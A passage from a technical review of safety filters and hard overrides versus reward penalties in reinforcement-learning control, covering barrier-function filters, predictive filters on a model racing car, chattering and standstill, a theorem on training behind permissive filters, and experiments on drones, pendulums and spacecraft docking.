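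A computer can't multiply by infinity, so Smaili and Berkane rewrite the formula in terms of the share, which rises smoothly from 0 at a chosen distance to 1 at the edge. If the share starts to rise at h = 24 m, it is one half at 52 m, where the advisor's +2 m/s² and the hard filter's −2 m/s² average to zero and the car holds its speed. Holding speed there breaks the rate condition, but safety depends on the condition only at the edge. The method is in effect a hard override, even though it looks like cost shaping, because no benefit can outweigh the penalty at the edge.

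The guarantee assumes that the command affects dh/dt directly and that the actuators have no limits. The evidence for smoother behaviour comes from simulations of a ground robot and a drone moving in a vertical plane. In both, the controller that followed the filter's velocity could use much lower gains when it had the derivative, which makes it less sensitive to disturbances.

### A filter for a racing car

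In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) tested a predictive filter on a real remote-controlled car at 1:28 scale, on a track 80 cm wide. To their knowledge, nobody had experimentally tested one on such a fast and strongly nonlinear system. The filter ran on a laptop 80 times a second and planned 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead. Its model had six state variables and included the forces that make tyres slide. The cost combined the distance from the advisor's command with a much smaller term for abrupt changes, which was meant to keep the filter from working against the advisor near the edge of the track.

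Most of the preparation went into the terminal set, since a car at racing speed can't always stop within 0.75 seconds. The team used states close to steady driving along the centre line, where a simple linear controller can keep the car on the track. They computed one such controller for each of 21 curvatures, covering bends with a radius down to 40 cm. A search from 1,000 random starting points found no state from which the car would leave the set.

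The team acknowledges two gaps in the guarantee. The terminal set is safe on any stretch of constant curvature, but the proof doesn't cover the points where one bend passes into the next. They also softened the track limits and the terminal constraint so that the solver would always have a solution. On the real car, how strictly the override enforced these constraints therefore depended on the penalties on the slack variables.

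In one test, a person drove normally at first, then deliberately failed to turn into corners or swerved towards the wall. The filter passed the normal commands almost unchanged, corrected both steering and throttle when the driving became dangerous, and kept the car on the track for the whole lap. In another test, the advisor was a neural network learning to imitate a racing controller. The network tried to cut corners in its first episode, and the filter intervened repeatedly, but within five episodes the network needed almost no major corrections. The published evidence is a set of plotted laps, with no count of interventions or comparison with a simpler filter.

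## What an override costs in performance

A common complaint about hard override is that it makes machines too cautious. Some people who build overrides share this concern, including the Johns Hopkins group that develops verified fallback controllers. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) warn in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* that the fallback and primary controllers may interfere with each other and impede progress towards the goal. They give no measurements, but the concern led the group to start a project on verifying the neural network itself.

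An override can make a controller overly conservative for several reasons, which need different remedies. The safe set may be too small, the filter may correct too late, or the machine may jitter at the edge of the safe set or stop there permanently.

### A safe set that is too small

Suppose the braking car drives through fog with 40 m of visibility. It may hold its speed only if, half a second later, it could still stop within what remains of the 40 m. If its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², the speed limit is 17.7 m/s. If the designer assumes only 2.5 m/s² when defining the safe set, the limit drops to 12.9 m/s, and the car loses more than a quarter of its speed for the whole journey.

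Some of this loss comes from the method used to find the set. Reachability analysis typically comes closer to the largest safe set than a barrier function does, according to Schoellig and colleagues. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) addresses this loss in filters that simulate a backup manoeuvre by letting the manoeuvre end anywhere in a larger region made up of many balls, instead of in the original backup set. With the same look-ahead, the machine can operate in every state the original filter allowed, and possibly in more.

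The rest of the performance loss comes from the margin for model error. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) flew a small drone that had to stay within 0.75 m of a centre point. Their filter allowed for the largest prediction error they had measured in test flights. The drone never came close to its limits, which the researchers attribute to this large margin and a strict speed limit.

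In later flights, the largest error was 0.127, but it was one of many outliers. The team therefore used the mean error plus three standard deviations, 0.052. This cut the margin by more than half, but the guarantee no longer covered the largest errors they had seen.

### Corrections that come too late

Making the smallest correction at every step does not necessarily minimize the total penalty. If the penalty is the square of the correction, one correction of 5 m/s² adds 25, while five corrections of 1 m/s² add 5 in total. A filter that uses only the present command does not compare these totals, so it may not make the five small corrections.

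Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, measured how much a safety filter corrects a controller's commands in simulation. A simple controller directs a drone to a target 14 m away, past two spherical obstacles. In one run, the drone starts from rest far from the obstacles, so a standard barrier-function filter passes the first command unchanged. The filter makes large corrections later, and the squared corrections over the flight add up to 218.0. An offline search found an equally safe flight with a total of 74.4.

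### Chattering

An advisor that steers towards a limit can get into a loop with the filter. The filter pushes the machine back, the advisor's next command is then safe and passes unchanged, and the machine returns to the limit. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this chatter, which also occurs in switching, on their drone. The advisor followed a path that reached 1.5 m to either side, twice as far as the limits allowed. Under a standard predictive filter, the drone swung back and forth near the limit by an average of 16.3 cm. The filter corrected only 76 of 497 commands, but the commands changed almost twelve times as sharply as the advisor's did without a filter.

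Chattering makes the ride rough and can also undermine the safety guarantee. The team warns that rapid changes in the commands may produce larger model errors than the test flights did.

To reduce the chattering, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed the filter's cost to include corrections over several steps instead of only the next one. They predicted the advisor's proposals for those steps by simulating it. With ten steps, the swing fell to 3.6 cm and the largest correction shrank by about a third, even though the filter corrected 194 commands instead of 76. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how much a filter disturbs the machine.

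They also tried a penalty on abrupt changes, like the one in the racing filter of Tearle and colleagues. It led to 299 corrections, and the commands still changed more than twice as sharply as with the ten-step filter. In simulation, the penalty also altered a rapid manoeuvre that was safe. The ten-step filter, however, works only with an advisor that it can simulate, which rules out a human pilot.

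### Standstill

Suppose a robot's advisor always commands a velocity straight towards the target, at a speed that would cover a tenth of the remaining distance in one second. A round pillar with a radius of 1 m stands in the way, with its centre 3 m from the target. When the robot reaches the far side of the pillar, 4 m from the target, the advisor commands 0.4 m/s into the pillar. The smallest safe correction is 0.4 m/s in the opposite direction, so the robot stops. The command and the correction are the same at every later step, so the robot stays there.

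A robot slightly to one side of this point slides round the pillar and reaches the target, so this standstill is rare in practice. But if the advisor reduces sideways error five times as fast as it closes the distance, its pull towards the centre line is stronger than the tendency to slide round. A robot anywhere on the pillar's edge within about 41° of the blocked point then drifts back to it and gets stuck.

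*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses such standstills for advisors that always reach the target without a filter. When a barrier-function filter is correcting a command, it lets h fall at exactly αh per second. If the machine is at rest, h isn't changing, so αh must be zero, and therefore h must be too. A standstill can therefore occur only at the edge of the safe set, and changing α cannot remove it.

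For machines with two state variables and a bounded obstacle, they show that the number of these points is odd, so there is always at least one. The pillar example has one with the plain advisor and three, one of them stable, with the advisor that corrects sideways error faster. In one of their examples, with a non-convex obstacle, the machine has a stable standstill whichever stabilising advisor the designer chooses. They also show that a filter can make a machine circle forever or drift away without limit, although suitable filter settings rule out endless circling in two dimensions.

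In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) studied quadratic programs that combine a barrier function with a condition for reaching the target. They found that even a linear system with a single convex obstacle can come to a stable standstill, and proposed an extension that avoids standstills at the edge of the safe region. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) gives another modified program for the same purpose. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) extends the analysis to several obstacles, which may overlap.

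### Making the filter part of the environment

Late corrections, chattering and standstill all arise because the advisor proposes actions as if there were no filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with the right filter, an advisor trained to account for it need not lose any performance.

They treat the filter as part of the world in which the advisor learns. In their *filtered Markov decision process*, the states are those in the largest safe set, and the advisor may propose any action. If it proposes a in state s, the machine carries out φ(s, a), where φ is the filter. The reward and the next state both depend on φ(s, a). The filter is *perfect* if it meets two conditions:

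- φ(s, a) always keeps the machine in the largest safe set, whatever the advisor proposes and whichever possible outcome follows.
- If a already does so, φ(s, a) = a.

Suppose the filter is permissive and never makes a mistake, and that from every state the advisor's expected return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible. By the theorem, the advisor and filter together then never fail, and their return is within ε of the best that any safe policy can achieve. As training brings ε towards zero, the performance lost to the override also approaches zero.

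The proof compares two equations. The best return V(s) in the filtered process satisfies

V(s) = max over all proposals a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E V(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state and E the expected value. The best return of a safe policy satisfies the same kind of equation, except that the maximum is over safe actions only and there is no filter. But the filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves every safe action alone, so the actions that come out of it are exactly the safe ones. The two maxima are therefore the same. Because γ is less than 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best returns are the same too.

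When the car's advisor proposes +2 m/s² at a gap of 52 m, switching and the smallest correction produce different commands. With either filter, the advisor can obtain any safe acceleration by proposing it, so the theorem covers both designs. Under switching, an advisor that keeps proposing +2 m/s² loses time because the filter brakes fully, so training favours proposals that the filter accepts. A robot stuck behind a pillar likewise earns less reward than one that drives round it, so getting stuck is not optimal if a safe way round exists.

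### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-wheel-drive car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of reinforcement learning tasks. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a target without touching any of four pillars or crossing the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns more reward for driving fast along a circle, again inside a wall. Each observation contains 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to compute the largest safe set on a grid.

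The team therefore trained a fallback policy and a neural network that estimates which states are safe, and built two approximate filters. One uses the network's estimate. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car nearly stops without failing.

The advisor was trained five times with each filter, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The simulating filter allowed no violations on either task. The filter that relied on the network allowed some, but fewer than either of the two methods tested without a filter. Those methods were ordinary reinforcement learning that ends an episode at the first violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which works with a budget for expected violations.

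On Goal, both filtered advisors earned about as much as ordinary reinforcement learning. CPO was far behind at 100,000 steps but caught up after longer training. On Circle, the advisor behind the simulating filter learned fastest and earned the most, even when CPO was trained for longer. Oh and colleagues suggest that high rewards on Circle lead the car towards the wall, so the filter saves the advisor many useless attempts.

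These results show that a filter need not reduce performance, but they don't test the theorem directly, because neither filter was perfect and nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks. The violation counts also exclude the fallback policy's training, which took 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the advisor needed on Goal. A designer could reuse the filter for other tasks with the same car and obstacles, so this training would not have to be repeated for each task.

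### Where the theorem applies

Assuming a perfect filter rules out the problem of a small safe set by definition. The proof also works for a smaller set if the filter allows every action that stays inside it, but the advisor then matches only the best policy within that set. The car with the overcautious filter would not exceed 12.9 m/s in the fog, however much training it had.

Some machines have no perfect filter. With unbounded noise, as in the car-following example of Zhong and colleagues, the largest safe set is empty, so the theorem does not apply. When the set is not empty, training must start inside it, because outside it every policy has some chance of failing.

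The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the best advisor. Oh and colleagues prove only that if an algorithm converges on ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards, it also converges on the filtered one, provided it still explores enough. Convergence proofs usually cover simplified settings, such as a table with one value for each state and action, rather than the large neural networks that designers train. They also don't establish how long training takes.

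The theorem does not cover an advisor trained without the filter. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the difference between training with and without the filter on drones flying a figure eight. A perfect flight would score 250 in simulation and 375 on the real drone.

| Advisor | Simulation | Real drone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and flown without the filter | 222.1 | not reported |
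| Trained without the filter, flown with it | 200.2 | 263.5 |
| Trained and flown with the filter | 214.1 | 316.1 |

The result of 222.1 is not a fair target, because those flights broke the limits. The figure-eight path itself extended slightly beyond the permitted space. With the filter on, the advisor trained with it scored 7% more in simulation and 20% more on the real drone than the one trained without it. Its training also differed in that every run started from a safe state and the advisor was penalized for each correction.

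### A learned estimate of future corrections

Some advisors cannot be retrained because they are hand-written or come from another supplier. For these, Autenrieb and colleagues change the filter instead. They train a neural network, W, to estimate the smallest total of squared corrections the machine will need from a given state onwards if it follows the advisor as closely as the barrier condition allows. An offline optimiser produced the training examples by computing 7,619 such totals for flights from 800 starting points.

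For each possible command u, the filter computes

r = W(next state) − W(present state) + |u − u_advisor|²

If W is exact, r is zero for the best command and positive for any command that makes the total larger than necessary. The filter then solves

minimise ½|u − u_advisor|² + (λ/2) · max(0, r − η)², subject to the barrier condition

where λ is a weight and η a tolerance, set to 20 and 0 in the tests. In the run that started from rest, the advisor's first command was safe but had r = 2.04. The filter made an immediate correction with a squared size of 0.72, which lowered the estimated future total by 0.70 and brought r close to zero.

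The network affects only the choice among commands that already meet the barrier condition. No matter how wrong W is, the machine stays in the safe set under the same assumptions as with the standard filter, and the new filter has a solution whenever the standard one does. A poor estimate can still cause unnecessary corrections, and there is no general guarantee that the total will fall.

Autenrieb and colleagues tested the filter on 100 new starting points and compared it with the standard filter and with one that plans 15 steps ahead:

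| Filter | Mean total of squared corrections | Mean computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200.5 | 0.3 ms |
| With learned estimate | 101.3 | 3.3 ms |
| Planning 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 25.0 ms |

The learned estimate reduced the total in all 100 cases, by 49.5% on average. Two more networks trained from different random starts gave reductions of 50.6% and 49.2%. Every flight was safe and reached the target. In the run from rest, the drone kept at least 22 cm away from the obstacles, compared with 6 cm under the standard filter.

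The obstacles stayed in the same places in training and testing, and the filter's model of the drone matched the simulation exactly. A different advisor or a new layout would change the totals W must predict. The team also measured performance by closeness to the advisor, so the measure is only as useful as the advice, and they did not compare flight times.

The filter is also no longer permissive, because it sometimes changes a safe command to avoid larger corrections later. The theorem of Oh and colleagues requires every safe action to pass unchanged, so it would not cover an advisor trained behind this filter.

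## Experiments that set penalties against overrides

The guarantees for penalties assume an exactly optimal policy, and those for overrides assume a correct model. In practice, trained policies are not exactly optimal and models do not match real machines exactly, so experiments are needed to find out which method works better. Oh and colleagues found that a reliable filter prevented all violations in Safety Gymnasium without reducing return, but neither of the methods they compared it with was a plain penalty.

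### A learned correction against a shaped reward

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran an early direct comparison of penalties and overrides on four simulated tasks. They wanted a controller that never breaks a limit, even while it is learning. In two of the tasks, the controller sets a ball's velocity to move it towards a changing target, either along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it fires a spaceship's thrusters to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ends as soon as the ball leaves its region or the ship touches a wall.

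Their override is a smallest correction called a *safety layer*. It predicts a safety signal c, such as how close the ship is to a wall, one step ahead:

c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

Here a is the action, and g(s) describes how strongly each part of the action affects the signal in state s. If the proposed action would push c above its limit, the layer corrects the action with the same projection as the closed-form barrier filter, assuming that at most one limit matters at a time. The layer gets g from a neural network with ten hidden neurons, trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions on each task, rather than from the machine's equations.

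The penalised advisor had no such layer. It received a reward of −1 in the ball tasks and −1,000 in the spaceship tasks whenever the ball or spaceship came within a margin M of the boundary. Dalal and colleagues tried six margins between 0.08 and 0.23 (the corridor is 1 unit wide) and kept the best one for each task. All the advisors learned with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, in ten runs per setting.

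None of the 40 runs with the safety layer broke a limit. When the researchers used the penalty instead, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation whatever the margin, and the best margin varied between tasks without a clear pattern. The layer also earned the highest return on the ball tasks, ahead of the best penalty. On the spaceship tasks, only the advisor with the layer learned to reach the target. The penalty gave worse results there than no penalty, which surprised the researchers.

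The way the penalty worked may explain this. A ship near a wall loses 1,000 at every step until it leaves the margin or crashes, and a crash ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a ship that needs ten steps to leave loses about 9,600, while one that hits the wall after two steps loses about 2,000. Reaching the target earns only 1,000, which is too little to make up the difference, so crashing is the better choice. A large one-off penalty for touching the wall would have removed this incentive, but the experiments did not include one.

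The layer had a perfect record in these experiments, but no proof guarantees it. The layer has no safe set and checks only the next step, so it relies on a small gap between its limits and the real walls to give the ship room to slow down. For the braking car, a one-step check on the gap alone would need a margin of 40 m at 20 m/s, which is the car's whole stopping distance. A more accurate g does not necessarily make the layer safer. When Dalal and colleagues collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted the signal more accurately but the layer performed worse.

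### The same safety test, enforced or penalised

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) used the same safety test for both the penalty and the override. Its learned advisor has to balance a machine while reading the sensors as rarely as possible, to save computation and bandwidth. At each reading, it chooses a command and how long to hold it. A longer average interval between readings counts as better performance, provided the machine stays upright.

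The test predicts the machine's tilt at the end of the chosen interval. In the override version, if the predicted tilt exceeds the limit, a standard linear controller takes over and acts at the shortest interval. In the penalised version, the machine still carries out the advisor's proposal, but the advisor receives a penalty. A Lagrangian multiplier sets the size of the penalty, aiming to keep penalised steps within 1% of the total.

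Both versions learned with a deep Q-network (DQN), which picks from a fixed list of actions. The table gives averages over three training runs, each tested on 100 episodes. The best checkpoint is the saved version of the policy with the highest average reward per step.

| Machine and version | Interval, best checkpoint | Steps over the limit | Interval, final policy | Steps over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
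| Pendulum, override | 0.385 s | 0% | 0.343 s | 0% |
| Pendulum, penalty | 0.304 s | 8.0% | 0.193 s | 43.5% |
| Cart-pole, override | 0.308 s | 0% | 0.150 s | 0% |
| Cart-pole, penalty | 0.149 s | 0% | 0.121 s | 0.3% |
| Planar quadrotor, override | 0.281 s | 0% | 0.151 s | 0% |
| Planar quadrotor, penalty | 0.188 s | 35.4% | 0.132 s | 59.4% |

The override did better on both counts, although the best penalised policy for the cart-pole also stayed within the limit. That policy's intervals were half as long as the override's, and shorter than the 0.212 s that a classical rule achieved without learning. Haroon and colleagues suggest that an advisor behind an override can choose long intervals during training, while a penalised one has to be more cautious.

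The pendulum can exceed its 8.6° limit without crashing, because an episode ends only at 60°. The planar quadrotor's limit is 9.6°, and its episodes end at 30°. On the cart-pole, both angles are 12°, so an episode can contain at most one violation. The 0.3% therefore looks harmless, although many of those episodes ended early. The results also varied widely between training runs. For the final pendulum policies, the standard deviation across the three runs was 49 percentage points, which is larger than the average.

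The override also performed much worse at the end of training than at its best. On the planar quadrotor, the average interval fell from 0.281 to 0.151 s, and the override intervened on 12% of steps instead of 2%. By then it performed only slightly better than the penalty, though it was still much safer.

### A zero that the proof doesn't cover

Haroon and colleagues say that the override has no violations "by construction", but its test has the same flaw as the look-ahead rule in switching. It checks only the predicted tilt, not whether the backup controller could still recover.

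Suppose the pendulum starts 5.7° from upright and is falling at 29° per second, within the experiment's range of starting positions. The advisor proposes no torque for 0.05 s. The predicted tilt is 7.3°, so the proposal passes the test. When the advisor proposes the same again, the proposal fails the test and the backup controller applies full torque. The pendulum is already moving too fast to stop before the 8.6° limit, and it turns back only at about 9.9°.

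Their proof does not exclude this, as they acknowledge in an appendix. It shows that a Lyapunov function does not increase while the backup controller is in charge, assuming a linear model and a motor that can deliver the torque the controller commands. Since the function combines tilt and speed, the tilt can grow for a while as the speed falls. The zeros in the table therefore describe how these policies behaved in these tests, and the override alone does not guarantee them.

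### A penalty that kept up

The penalty matched the override when the same researchers repeated the comparison on a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions and has 12 state variables. The quadrotor had too many possible actions for DQN, so both versions learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions that rewards some randomness in the policy.

| Version | Interval, best checkpoint | Interval, final policy | Steps over the limit |
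|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 0.302 s | 0.296 s | 0% |
| Penalty | 0.312 s | 0.311 s | 0% |

The penalised advisor was as safe as the other and read its sensors slightly less often. The comparison used only one training run per version, tested on 100 episodes, so the small difference in how often they read their sensors may be due to chance.

Here too, neither version has a guarantee. The override lacks one because its backup controller is unstable on this machine, even at the shortest interval the experiment allowed. In the linear model, some deviations grow by 19% at every step while the backup is in control. Fortunately, the override never had to act in the tests. Haroon and colleagues point out that a redesigned backup controller or a shorter interval could restore the proof, whereas there is no comparable way to obtain one for the penalty.

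Haroon and colleagues attribute the penalty's success on the large quadrotor to SAC, saying that its bonus for randomness kept the policy away from the limit. If they are right, much of the penalty's trouble on the smaller machines may have come from DQN. When SAC replaced DQN on those machines, the override almost never had to act, which supports this explanation. But they tested a penalised SAC advisor only on the large quadrotor, so its performance on the other three machines is unknown.

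### Penalty weights from one to a million

Neither of these comparisons varied the size of the penalty systematically. *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (Giacomelli, Saccani and colleagues, 2025) did, but it compared penalties with constrained training instead of an override. A simulated robot has to reach a target quickly, avoid a round obstacle and keep its speed along each axis below 0.5 m/s. The design of its neural network controller guarantees stability for any weights but does not enforce the speed limit.

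The penalised version receives a penalty whenever its margin to the speed limit shrinks by more than 20% in one step, which violates the discrete barrier condition with κ = 0.2. The constrained version keeps a copy of every training run and clips the speeds in the copy to the limit. Training then pulls the real run towards the copy, and the pull grows stronger where the two continue to differ. Clipping happens only during training, so nothing corrects the finished controller's commands.

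Both versions trained on eight scenarios for 6,900 passes. The table gives the results on 50 new scenarios. The task cost mainly reflects how slowly the robot reaches the target. The last column is the sum of squared excess speeds over all tests.

| Version | Average task cost | Total squared excess speed |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, weight 1 | 242 | 1,218 |
| Penalty, weight 100 | 377 | 18.9 |
| Penalty, weight 10,000 | 457 | 5.2 |
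| Penalty, weight 100,000 | 487 | 3.0 |
| Penalty, weight 1,000,000 | 512 | 0.75 |
| Constrained training | 470 | 0.39 |

The total squared excess covers 25,000 speed readings, so the root-mean-square excess is 0.22 m/s, almost half the speed limit, with a penalty weight of 1 and 0.004 m/s with constrained training. No penalty weight produced smaller violations than constrained training. A weight of 10,000 has the task cost closest to that of constrained training, 3% lower, but its total squared excess is 13 times as large.

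The heaviest speed penalty, with a weight of a million, caused a different kind of failure. In both versions, avoiding the obstacle is just another term in the cost. At this weight that term hardly counted, and there were collisions in the tests. There were none at any other weight. Raising one penalty therefore lowers the relative weight of every other goal, including other safety goals.

Constrained training did not eliminate violations either, because the simulated disturbances are Gaussian and therefore unbounded. Giacomelli and colleagues note that hard guarantees would require further assumptions about the noise.

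### Unequal tuning

In most of these experiments, the researchers tuned the penalty less than the override. Dalal and colleagues varied where the penalty applied but not its size. Haroon and colleagues tried 11 weights on long intervals when training the override version, chose a suitable one for each machine, and reused those weights for the penalised version. For the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor, the chosen weight was the largest they tried, which may have led the penalised advisor to take risks that an override would have blocked. They report only one budget and one step size for the multiplier.

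The override version also penalised its advisor, deducting 100 points of reward each time the override stepped in, so the experiment compares a penalty alone with a penalty combined with an override. The multiplier in the penalty-only version adapts much more gently at first. With a step size of 0.01, each update can raise it by at most 0.0099, so it needs more than 10,000 updates to reach 100.

Even the sweep by Giacomelli and colleagues was uneven in one respect, because the step size shrank during training for the constrained version but stayed fixed for the penalised version. Large penalties produce large gradients, which may need smaller steps, so the fixed step size could account for some of the poor results at the highest penalty weights.

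*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more careful comparison of a provably safe method with penalties. All versions use the same tasks, rewards, starting states, network settings and ten random seeds. On a quadrotor task, the safe method and the penalised advisor both start with a policy that already follows the path well, so the advisor does not fail merely because it explores badly at first. However, the only penalties tested are 1 and 1,000, with none in between, where the satellite's thresholds of 111 and 136 lay.

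### Unequal information

An override needs to predict what an action will do, while a penalised advisor usually has to learn this by trial and error. In the experiments of Dalal and colleagues, the safety layer started with a model learned from 1,000 episodes, and the penalised advisor started without one. Those episodes ended whenever a random action broke a limit, and the layer's count of zero violations excludes any that occurred during this data collection. The researchers assume that a real machine's operating logs would already contain such data.

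Haroon and colleagues reduced this inequality by using the same prediction in both versions. But only the override version had the backup controller, which engineers had designed from the machine's equations. Their penalised advisor could have started its training by imitating that controller.

Giacomelli and colleagues left safety filters out of their comparison partly because, they argue, it would be unfair to compare their method with ones based on a known barrier or Lyapunov function, which theirs does not assume. This makes sense for a study of training methods, but a designer who already has a good model and a backup controller has no reason not to use them. That designer may care more about which complete system works better than about whether the override itself made the difference.

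The choice of measure also favours the override. If researchers count violations with the same test that the override enforces, a correct override will have zero violations however badly the controller performs the task. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list deadlock and situations where no correction is acceptable among the open problems of hard barrier filters. A robot that stands still behind a pillar for the whole test has no violations, so its failure shows up only in the return.

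## Training the advisor with the override in place

A machine that must not crash needs its filter during training too, but the filter then changes the data the advisor learns from. Suppose the braking car is moving at 20 m/s with a gap of 52 m, and its advisor proposes +2 m/s². The smallest correction reduces this to +0.93 m/s². The learning algorithm records the step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state, but there are two actions, the proposed one and the executed one. The designer has to decide which of them to credit with the result, and whether to penalize the advisor for the intervention.

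### Five records of the same step

Let x be the state, u_advisor the proposal, u the executed action, r the reward, x′ the next state and c the charge. A hat marks a quantity that the filter's model predicts.

| Credit goes to | Stored record | What it teaches about +2 m/s² at 52 m |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal | (x, u_advisor, r, x′) | It has the same result as +0.93 m/s² |
| The proposal, with a charge | (x, u_advisor, r − c, x′) | It has that result and costs c |
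| The executed action | (x, u, r, x′) | Nothing |
| Both | The previous two records together | It costs c, and +0.93 m/s² does not |
| The executed action, plus a prediction | (x, u, r, x′) and (x, u_advisor, r̂, x̂′) | It leaves the car unable to stop |

The first four come from *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022). Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) took the fifth from the Neural Simplex Architecture. They describe it in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* but left it for future work.

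Crediting the proposal treats the filter as part of the world, as the theorem on training behind a permissive filter does. The resulting record accurately describes the filtered car, but it does not show that +2 m/s² is dangerous. Crediting the executed action gives a record that accurately describes the car with or without a filter. *Off-policy* algorithms, such as SAC and DQN, can use this record because they can learn from actions that something else chose. *On-policy* algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), assume that every recorded action came from the policy they are improving, and an action chosen by the filter breaks that assumption.

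Krasowski and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover at a point despite bounded disturbances. They trained two versions of PPO and three off-policy algorithms (SAC, DQN and TD3, a successor of DDPG), each with ten random seeds. One filter replaced an unsafe proposal with a random safe action, and another corrected it as little as possible. Both used the same safe set, and neither allowed a violation. The table averages the final policies' results within each group of algorithms. Rewards closer to zero are better.

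| Filter and record | PPO: reward | PPO: steps corrected | Off-policy: reward | Off-policy: steps corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement, proposal | −0.26 | 13% | −0.13 | 6% |
| Random replacement, proposal with charge | −0.20 | 5% | −0.14 | 6% |
| Random replacement, executed action | −0.43 | 84% | −0.13 | 4% |
| Smallest correction, proposal | −0.33 | 47% | −0.18 | 30% |
| Smallest correction, proposal with charge | −0.29 | 23% | −0.15 | 25% |
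| Smallest correction, executed action | −0.44 | 71% | −0.15 | 26% |

With PPO, crediting the executed action produced advisors that relied on the filter for most of the flying. With the off-policy algorithms, doing so made little difference under random replacement and helped slightly under the smallest correction.

Hamilton and colleagues saw the same failure with PPO on an inverted pendulum. With the filter on, an advisor trained on executed actions kept the pole up for all 200 steps of a test, but the filter intervened 28 times on average. Without the filter, the pole left its permitted range after an average of 65 steps. SAC, also trained on executed actions, learned the pendulum task well but failed to learn a harder spacecraft task.

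### Random replacement ahead of the smallest correction

On the quadrotor, random replacement earned more reward than the smallest correction, averaging −0.18 against −0.24 over the five algorithms when the reward was credited to the proposed action and no penalty was added. This is surprising because the smallest correction changes a proposal as little as possible. Random replacement also had to act on only 8% of steps, compared with 37% for the smallest correction. Krasowski and colleagues found that replacement also did better than action masking on average.

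One explanation they offer is that the smallest correction limits exploration. It moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe range, so the advisor gets far more practice with actions on the edge than with those inside it, whereas a random safe action could come from anywhere in the range. Small numerical errors also affected the smallest correction and sometimes left the optimiser without a solution.

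Random actions would make a real car unpleasant to ride in, and finding the whole set of safe actions may take too long. The usual alternative, switching to a backup controller, averaged −0.23, about the same as making the smallest correction. With a penalty for interventions, its average improved to −0.19, and the backup took over on 4% of steps instead of 20%. Both test tasks were simple and only required holding a machine at a fixed point, so the ranking may not carry over to a car that has to make progress along a road.

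### Advisors that need their filter

An advisor has become dependent on its filter if it performs much worse when the filter is off. To test for this, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 advisors, using ten random seeds for each of 88 configurations, and evaluated every final policy 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

The main task was docking a spacecraft that starts at rest 100 to 150 m from another craft and has to come within 20 m of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m. The table gives the share of successful dockings for PPO with two kinds of switching filter. One uses a formula for the recoverable region, and the other simulates the backup controller.

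| Task and filter | Charge in training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, formula | no | 85% | 83% |
| Two dimensions, formula | yes | 88% | 89% |
| Two dimensions, simulation | no | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions, simulation | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions, simulation | no | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions, simulation | yes | 89% | 92% |

When the formula-based filter was turned off, advisors trained with it but without a penalty docked almost as often as before. However, they exceeded the speed limit on 155 of 230 steps, while advisors trained with the penalty did so on about one step in 565. Success rates alone would not have shown that the unpenalized advisors still relied on the filter to limit their speed.

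Not every advisor trained without a penalty for overrides became dependent on the filter. In the pendulum task, PPO advisors that got credit for their proposals kept the pendulum upright with or without the filter. In the docking task, whether an advisor became dependent also varied with the random seed. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training behind a filter always carries a risk of dependence.

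Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Their shield blocks a move if the risk of a collision within the next few moves is too high. In two of the four training settings, it also charged the advisor 100 points for every move it blocked, the same as for losing a game. A deep Q-learning advisor that earned points for reckless attacks on its opponent won the following numbers of games out of 1,000:

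| Training | Shield off in tests | Shield on in tests |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield at 1% risk, no charge | 698 | 906 |
| Shield at 1% risk, with charge | 776 | 919 |
| Shield at 50% risk, with charge | 741 | 925 |

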